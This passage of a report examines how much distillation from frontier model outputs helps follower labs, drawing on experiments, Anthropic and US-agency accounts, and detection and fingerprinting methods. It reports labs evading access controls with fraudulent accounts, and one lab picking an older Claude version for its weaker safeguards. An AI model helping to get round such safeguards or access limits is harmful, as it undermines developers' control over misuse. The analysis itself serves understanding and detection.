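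The visitors also saw how much the labs rely on American tools. China Chatbot describes meeting technicians who were building their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, although it is not available in China. Nearly all the developers Lambert spoke to about their tools mentioned Claude.

These accounts come from official visits, and the labs wanted to make a good impression. Lambert told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs disputed Lambert's description of a friendly community, saying the rivalry was real but people had hidden it from a visitor.

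The labs' statements to their guests about training data may also be unreliable. In April, Lambert was surprised by how little data the labs seemed to buy from outside suppliers, but by July he was hearing about new Chinese data companies and labs that wanted to buy from them. Florian Brand, who had travelled with him, said he would put "error bars" on what the labs had told them.

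## Experiments on training one model with another model's outputs

Researchers can measure what distillation adds by training a model on another model's outputs and testing it before and after. Small models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming this way, for very little money. But the gain depends heavily on how good the student model was beforehand, and almost all the students in published experiments are far smaller than a follower lab's best model.

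### How a lab distils a model

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The lab chooses prompts. It can take them from competitions, textbooks, web forums or its own users, or have a model write new ones.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the output, which may be a bare answer or may include a reasoning trace, meaning the intermediate steps the teacher writes before answering. It can send the same prompt several times to collect different solutions.
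3. It filters the results. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run the teacher's code on test cases, and the lab may also remove text that is hard to read.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

This training reduces the student's loss, which is the average, over all the teacher's tokens, of:

−log(probability that the student gave to the token)

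A token to which the student assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 5% adds 3.0. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher's text contains tokens that the student had rated unlikely. This method requires only the teacher's text, not the full probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used.

Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that labs have used collections of around a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is now often harder than getting answers to them.

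A weakness of this method is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it may make a mistake the teacher would never make, and its training contains no examples of how to continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt itself and the teacher grades each token:

grade = log(teacher's probability for the token ÷ student's probability for the token)

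Suppose the student gives "54" a probability of 50% and writes "7 × 8 = 54". Given the same text, the teacher assigns "54" a probability of 1%. The grade is log(0.01 ÷ 0.5), or about −3.9, so training makes "54" less likely at that point. If the teacher gives a token 90% and the student gives it 60%, the grade is about +0.4 and the token becomes more likely. RL often gives a single score for the whole attempt, whereas these grades show where the attempt went wrong.

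On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and the APIs of closed frontier models do not normally supply them. A follower can use the method with open-weight models or its own, but not easily with Claude or GPT. It could instead use a closed model to score whole answers during RL. Lambert doubts this helps much, because the scores are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. He says on-policy distillation from several teachers at once is becoming more important to post-training.

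### Early students copied style more than ability

In 2023 many developers believed they could nearly match ChatGPT by training a small open model on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They collected about 50,000 conversations users had shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. Their largest training set had 150 million tokens.

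About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam subjects and programming, which had known correct answers, the students did no better than before the training and sometimes did worse. In one example, a student's explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms followed ChatGPT's format of an overview, list and summary, but the content was completely wrong.

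Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these brought the students' accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model, however, improved broad ability far more than adding imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of relying on imitation.

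### What small models learned from R1

DeepSeek reported a much better result in January 2025. It trained six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is nearly 30 times as many tokens as in the largest experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, but 0.03% as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3-Base model. Creating the examples took 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek values at $10,000.

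*DeepSeek-R1* describes the examples as outputs of R1, but its appendix shows that about 600,000 of them came from an unfinished version that DeepSeek had already trained with RL. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the data and methods behind its earlier V3 model.

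The paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, with no RL afterwards, although DeepSeek had the teacher's weights and could have trained the students on the teacher's full output probabilities. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also classifies the method as supervised distillation. A rival with only API access could have done the same if the API showed complete reasoning traces.

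DeepSeek also trained V3-Base on these examples as a step towards the final R1, which allows a rare comparison between small students and a very large one that learned from the same data. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming).

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
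|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| V3-Base student | 671 billion | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Teacher (intermediate R1) | 671 billion | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |

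The largest student did at least as well as its teacher on all three tests. The examples were therefore enough to bring a student to the teacher's level, and the smaller students fell short because they could not learn as much from them. But DeepSeek had built the teacher from the same base model, V3-Base, so the largest student already had the knowledge that the teacher's reasoning drew on. A follower whose base model is weaker than the frontier lab's lacks that advantage.

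A student model's performance depends on more than its size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student slightly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on AIME, though not on GPQA Diamond. This supports the 2023 conclusion that a lab benefits from a good base model even if it intends to distil.

### Why distillation worked better in 2025

DeepSeek's experiment used better base models and far more data than the other, and it trained them on long reasoning traces instead of mostly ordinary chat answers. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed.

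DeepSeek's data was also narrower than its size suggests. By the paper's count, mathematics and code made up 75% of the examples and 92% of the tokens. DeepSeek tested the student models mainly on mathematics, code and science. Its experiment was closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to the attempt to copy everything ChatGPT could do.

The results were uneven for the smallest student, which had 1.5 billion parameters. On AIME it scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training had taught it to work through competition problems at length without making it a better model overall than GPT-4o.

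### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It applied RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | RL only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

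RL brought the model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, but distillation did better on every test. In earlier trials, DeepSeek had found that RL did not raise the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, because their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. RL worked better on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. That was still less than half the score of the distilled 7-billion-parameter student, though the student had a newer base model.

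A likely reason for the difference is that a small model rarely produces a long, correct solution for RL to reinforce, whereas a teacher can supply thousands.

This comparison does not show that distillation is better for a large lab. The full-size R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, beat all six small distilled models on AIME. Distillation also requires someone to train the teacher first. DeepSeek spent about 101,000 GPU hours on RL for R1-Zero, 20 times as many as it spent creating the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond present abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

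### Questions can matter more than the teacher

DeepSeek published one recipe and did not show which parts of it mattered. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out. In each, they changed one step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

The source of the questions had a large effect on test scores. With R1 answering every question, the best source of programming problems led to an average score of 27.5 on the coding tests, while the weakest listed source led to 7.0. One or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 8 or 16. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question also helped, because it enlarged the dataset without new questions.

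DeepSeek filtered the answers, but Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong or poor answers and found that none significantly improved the student model. They got better results by choosing harder questions, or questions that models answer at greater length.

Their most surprising result was that QwQ-32B produced better students than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests the team cared about. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes QwQ-32B as Alibaba's strongest reasoning model before its Qwen3 series. QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, so its way of writing may have been easier for the student to learn, but the result alone does not explain why it was the better teacher.

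The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, learned from 1.2 million examples and solved 69.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student in the same tests. So some of the apparent limit on small models in DeepSeek's results came from its training examples. Some of the improvement may also come from the starting model, because DeepSeek used a mathematical version of Qwen, while Guha and colleagues used a general one.

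### Do frontier models make better teachers?

The experiments with R1 and QwQ used open-weight teachers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used three commercial ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These are current products from frontier labs but not their strongest models. The student was a Llama model with three billion parameters, tested on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

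| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K the traces raised the student's score from 3.4% to more than 50%. The student may have been better at arithmetic than its starting score implies. The untrained model scored below 1%, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the form the test required. A student that sees only final answers may also learn to state a number at once instead of working it out. The comparison shows that worked solutions are much more useful than bare answers, but not that they must come from a frontier lab.

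In the main part of their study, Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly the same as with the commercial teachers, although the set-ups may differ in some details. For this student and these problems, a free model small enough to run on a single chip was about as good a teacher as a current product from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

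The student's size does not fully explain its low scores on MATH. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, half as large, solved 83.9% of a 500-problem sample from the same test. It started from a base model specialised in mathematics and learned from hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples, whereas the Llama student started from a general model and had about 5,000 training problems. The base model and the amount of data together made a difference of almost 70 percentage points, while the choice among the three commercial teachers made a difference of about four.

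Companies usually show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning. Allouah and colleagues find that a student model still learns something from summaries, though less than from complete traces. Lambert, who is more doubtful, says the data would be very hard to train on without the full traces, and that labs get them by circumventing the way the API is meant to work. Both may be right, because a summary can contain all the steps of a school word problem but leave out most of the trial and error in a long piece of research or programming.

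Lambert also reports that a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher than the strongest models. He says the developers of OpenThoughts and of Olmo, the Allen Institute's fully open models, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. He works on Olmo's post-training, so he knows these difficulties well, but he is also a prominent advocate of open models. If his observation applies to follower labs too, they may depend less on the latest Claude or GPT than their critics assume. They would still be distilling, possibly from a model that was itself trained on a frontier model's outputs.

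### How broad the gains are

Distillation seems to help much more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI compared models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with models that reached the same scores through more pre-training. Matching the distilled models took several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch suspects that the MATH result is a poor measure of overall ability, because a general improvement should not vary this much between tests.

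The evidence for broader savings is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch. Its developers used distillation but also made other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. Epoch also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

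From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make models several times more compute-efficient across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities.

Distilled models remain weak on factual knowledge. OpenThinker3-7B improved greatly on mathematics and code, but it scored 10.2 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, compared with 12.7 for the Qwen model it started from. With scores this low, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The student that Huang and colleagues distilled from o1 had the same weakness. A few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a model to reason at length, but they cover only a small part of what a larger model learned in pre-training.

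### Training that distillation does not replace

A distilled model can usually improve further with RL. Guha and colleagues compare two such models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which other teams made by applying RL to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Across 12 tests they averaged 52.9 and 51.6, compared with 42.9 for the model they started from. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 without any RL, so better training examples helped slightly more than adding RL to the older ones, though a lab can do both.

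At full size, RL after distillation improved programming and answers to ordinary requests more than mathematics. When DeepSeek applied the final round of RL to the V3-Base student, its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But its rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The gain in mathematics was probably small because the student had already learned most of what it could from such problems through the examples of a teacher trained with RL.

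Lambert sees distillation as a way to start training in a new area. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. A follower could collect physics problems, have a frontier model solve them, and train on the solutions until its own model sometimes succeeds. It would then have to generate and filter more data and do a lot of RL to approach the level of a model such as Kimi K3. Distillation would therefore help a lab that is behind only if the lab could also do this later data work and RL.

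He thinks distillation is becoming less important as labs spend more on RL. When post-training was mainly imitation, good examples from a stronger model accounted for much of the improvement over the base model, but RL now accounts for a larger share. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Distillation could also still have a large effect, because RL might fail or take much longer without those first examples.

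### Why small students do not settle the question

Most follower labs accused of copying have models with hundreds of billions of parameters and scores close to the frontier, so the experiments with small student models could overstate or understate what distillation does for them.

These experiments overstate how much distillation helps a follower lab if the gain comes mostly from how far behind the student model was. A 3-billion-parameter model that solves almost no school problems can improve by 50 points, but a follower's model that already solves 95% of them cannot. Small models also benefit less from reinforcement learning (RL), the alternative to distillation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model gained much less from RL than from distillation, whereas its full-size model did very well with RL alone. For a large lab, the useful comparison is between distillation and its own well-funded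 post-training, not between distillation and no further training.

The experiments understate how much a follower can gain from another model's outputs if a larger student can learn more from them. DeepSeek's results suggest that it can, since V3-Base reached its teacher's level after training on the same examples that left the 1.5-billion-parameter student far below it. A follower with a strong base model might therefore need only a modest amount of text to learn an ability that its own RL had not yet produced.

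The tests also differ from what labs now compete on. Mathematics and programming problems have short answers that a program can check, while much of the recent progress at the frontier has been in agents that work for hours with tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) extends the OpenThoughts project to agents, but we can't infer from the mathematics results whether recordings of an agent's work teach a model as well as worked solutions do.

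A direct test would put two copies of a follower lab's best base model through the lab's full post-training, one with outputs from frontier models in the data and one without. Researchers would give both copies the same compute and replace the missing data as well as they could. The difference in the copies' scores would show how much the outputs added. Only a lab with a near-frontier base model could run this test, and it would have strong commercial and political reasons not to publish a large difference.

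## Evidence that follower labs use frontier outputs

Follower labs do not publish how much frontier outputs add to their best models, so outsiders rely on less direct evidence: frontier labs' records of who uses their models, papers and patents in which Chinese researchers describe their methods, and audits that compare the wording of different models. This evidence makes it likely that several leading Chinese labs have collected frontier outputs for training, but it does not measure how much those outputs improved their models.

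### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each one request and the model's answer) to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the labs got access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses and other data attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users. Anthropic says the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also says the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's public product plans.

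Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered more labs and gave much higher counts.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Main uses described in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning data for Qwen models; help with research |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Answering Kimi customers; training data |
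| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Answering DeepSeek customers; training data |
| Zhipu AI | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Mostly cleaning reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Writing and judging training data |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Probably training data |

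The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The counts are a poor guide to which lab used Claude most intensively, because Anthropic counted over different periods. DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day. If Moonshot spread its requests evenly over three months, it sent fewer than a third as many a day.

It is also uncertain how many requests came from each lab. Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba were passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs used the same resellers.

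DeepSeek's September total is 80 times its February total, but its use may not have grown 80-fold. Anthropic does not give the period the February count covers, and it strengthened its detection during the year.

### What the labs used Claude for

Only some of this traffic collected answers for another model to imitate. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

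Labs also used Claude as a judge. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had it grade answers against set criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning (RL). Zhipu had it score and filter training data.

Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments and research network designs. This is closer to using a research assistant than to distillation, because it would help Alibaba even if none of Claude's text entered its training data. A lab that lost access to frontier models would lose this help too.

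The number of exchanges also overstates the number of training examples. An agent working on a programming task sends a new request after each step. If a typical task took 30 requests (an invented figure), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about five million tasks. That would still be several times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models in 2025.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report equal less than a fifth of those examples, even if each exchange counts as a separate example. That count gave little reason to think DeepSeek depended on Claude, although the company could have used other frontier models or accounts that Anthropic missed.

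### Whether the answers ended up in training

A company that sells access to a model can see the requests and answers, but not what the customer does with the answers. If 100 engineers at a lab each sent 50 requests a day through a coding assistant, they would produce 150,000 exchanges in a month. That is as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, and the lab might not have trained on any of them.

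Anthropic says that tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, do not resemble normal use. Several labs also asked Claude to write out its reasoning in full, which is much more useful for training a model than for getting a single answer. These patterns make training the most plausible purpose of the requests, but they do not show which answers a lab kept or which model it trained on them.

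MiniMax's behaviour is also hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently wanted outputs from the newest model.

Other labs used older models. Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July, although Opus 4.8 was available by June, when Zhipu was already using it. This fits Nathan Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, but older models may also have been easier to distil. Anthropic says Zhipu chose Opus 4.6 for some of its work because it thought that model's safeguards were weaker.

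Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not explain how it knows which models received them. It also says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In this case it is clearer how Anthropic could know, because the records of those requests could show the training itself. Anthropic says SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which would not appear in a count of its own requests.

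Even proof that a lab trained on frontier outputs would not show how much its model improved. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. But it does not give the scores or the size of the student models, so the result does not show whether a model already close to the frontier would gain as much.

### GLM-5.3 and the restricted model

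Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits about five months after Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so Zhipu seems to have developed this ability without that model's outputs.

GLM-5.3 may still have had help from a comparable model. According to Anthropic, before GLM-5.3 came out, Zhipu wrote hacking problems, collected solutions from another American lab's best model, and had Opus 4.6 grade them. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results.

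If this account is right, GLM-5.3 is not a clear example of independent progress. It also doesn't show that Zhipu needed frontier outputs, because nobody has published a version of the model trained without them.

### The American government's case

Other frontier labs have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts on Gemini. All three companies are unlikely to have misread their records in the same way, but they compete with the labs they accuse.

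On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI, and that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

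The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the activity that distillation is central. But a lab can distill on a large scale and still owe most of its progress to other work. The agencies put the outputs at billions of tokens in total. Even 10 billion would be less than 0.1% of the text on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2. The outputs could still have been important, because good post-training data can improve a model far more per token than web text. To show that distillation was central, the agencies would need to estimate what the labs could have achieved without it.

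The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 was still released after the period they give.

The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Either the agencies had other information or Anthropic left out the Moonshot case.

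In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific skills they list are mostly those of a general assistant, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone. Even if that is true, DeepSeek trained R1 partly by imitation, so the advisory could still be largely correct.

Anthropic's policy aims are another reason for caution. It supports American restrictions on chip exports, and critics cite the rapid progress of Chinese labs as a sign that the restrictions do not work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That claim goes well beyond what its counts of exchanges show. The counts may be accurate, but outside researchers cannot check them without the underlying records.

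### How China has replied

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory a day after the agencies published it. In a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and said that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence.

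In its statement, the ministry defended distillation in general more than it answered the accusations against particular labs. Chinese officials similarly defended distillation as standard practice in private talks in Chengdu that July, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

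Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without permission. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. If so, at least some of them are unsure whether their own use counts as organised collection.

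Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap, and neither side offered a measurement. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What Chinese papers and patents show

Papers and patents are better evidence of training than access records, because the researchers state which outputs they used and which model they trained. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to its report in The Straits Times. Companies have developed software to automate distillation and hire specialists to prepare the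 training material.

One of the review's examples is the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described a more practical project. They had GPT-4o write plans for several AI agents working together on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans so that it could organise such work. GPT-4o had been a leading model in 2024 but was well behind the frontier by 2026, so distilling it was not a way to catch up with the best American models.

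A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay once for an expensive American model's answer to a difficult question, then reuse that answer whenever it trains a local model. The Chinese government encourages distillation for similar reasons. In January 2026 eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, where a small model that is cheap to run may be good enough. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

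Most of these examples therefore concern models built for a different purpose than DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3. A manufacturer wants a cheap model for a narrow task, while a leading follower lab wants one that rivals frontier models across many tasks.

In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. The company was thus openly training on outputs from American models a year before the activity in Anthropic's report, but the paper does not show that Alibaba's largest models used the same data.

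If the top follower labs train their best models on frontier outputs, they have good reasons not to disclose it, since they could lose access to the frontier models or face sanctions. The lack of a public admission is therefore weak evidence that they do not distil.

### Comparing the models themselves

If a lab will not describe its training data, an auditor can look for traces of another model in the outputs of the lab's model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation (2025)* proposes two tests. In the first, the auditor tries many prompts designed to get past the description of itself that the model was trained to give, and checks whether any answer identifies it as another company's model. Some of the measurements exclude prompts that contain words about identity, because the model could simply repeat them. The second test scores how similar the model's answers are to those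 of a reference model.

The amount of AI-written text now on the web weakens both tests. DeepSeek says, for example, that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Such pages could teach a model to write like ChatGPT, or to say that OpenAI made it, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a prompt. Resemblance to a widely quoted chatbot is therefore weak evidence of deliberate distillation. Web text would be a less likely explanation if a model's output resembled reasoning that a company does not normally show its customers.

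*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs (2026)* finds it quite difficult to tell from a finished model alone whether it was trained on the outputs of another model, its "teacher", but easier with an earlier version for comparison. The method measures how much more strongly the later version favours each possible teacher's answers than the earlier version did. Suppose both versions favour GPT's answers equally, but only the later one strongly favours Claude's. Claude is then the more likely teacher, because the earlier version already resembled GPT.

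The study covers a simplified case that excludes models with several teachers or several stages of distillation, whereas the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of using 12 different models. The later version might also have learned from newer web pages that contain more of Claude's text, so the comparison only partly solves the problem.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity (2026)* presents SCOUT, a method for identifying a student model's teacher using only the current text outputs of the student and the possible teachers. Its developers tested it on public models that other groups had made by further training students distilled from DeepSeek's R1, in some cases with RL. SCOUT picked the documented teacher from the candidates every time, which suggests that traces of a teacher can survive a good deal of later training.

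This persistence also makes the results harder to interpret. A group that builds on a model distilled from R1 can end up with a model that resembles R1 without collecting R1's answers itself. Similarly, a model might resemble Claude because its developer started from another open model that had been trained on Claude's answers, or used that model's answers as training data.

A frontier lab can get stronger evidence by planting a hidden pattern in its outputs. Suppose that at each step the teacher secretly marks half of the possible tokens and chooses marked ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. A model that never saw this text should use marked tokens about half the time. Over 10,000 independent choices it would use about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If a suspect model uses 5,200, then:

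(5,200 − 5,000) ÷ 50 = 4 standard deviations

An unrelated model would score that high by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

Marking a teacher model's answers with a pattern strong enough for a student model to learn can make those answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student to predict which token choices will be easiest to detect after training. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this method made detection more reliable than earlier methods did, with little loss of quality, even without knowledge of the student's design. A positive result would show that a model had learned from the marked text, but the text could have reached it through the web or another model.

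Anthropic's September report raises a further problem for auditors. If Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes pass customers' requests to Claude, an auditor who uses their online services may unknowingly compare Claude with itself. The answers would match closely even if neither company had trained on Claude's outputs. Auditors can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. The same precaution applies to benchmarks, since forwarded requests could make a follower's model look better than it is.

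### American labs use other labs' outputs too

At least one American lab has also trained on outputs from a Chinese lab's model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model in July 2026. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026) reports that in the first stage of post-training, the company trained the model to imitate synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It then applied large-scale RL, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

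Although Inkling imitated Kimi K2.5 early in post-training, it went on to beat that model on at least one test. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 1,257 and Kimi K2.5 scored 1,185 on a leaderboard where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. The company has not shown how much the borrowed data helped. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that the company plans to use only its own post-training data for its next model.

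Inkling partly supports the Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard. The two cases differ in permission, since Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs. But permission doesn't affect what a student model learns, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly.

Elon Musk's company xAI has also trained its models on the output of a competitor, OpenAI. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites a statement by OpenAI that Musk admitted this under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

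Chinese labs can also learn from one another's open models. A lab that downloads a rival's weights can use both strict distillation and the on-policy method, and no frontier lab would have a record of it.

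## Statistical studies of compute, shared progress and developer-specific technique

Several teams have used test scores from many models to estimate how much AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. They find that compute drives most of the improvement in the strongest models, while better methods quickly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. But they can't tell from their data whether a follower lab invented its methods, read about them, or trained on a frontier model's outputs.

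### The MIT study

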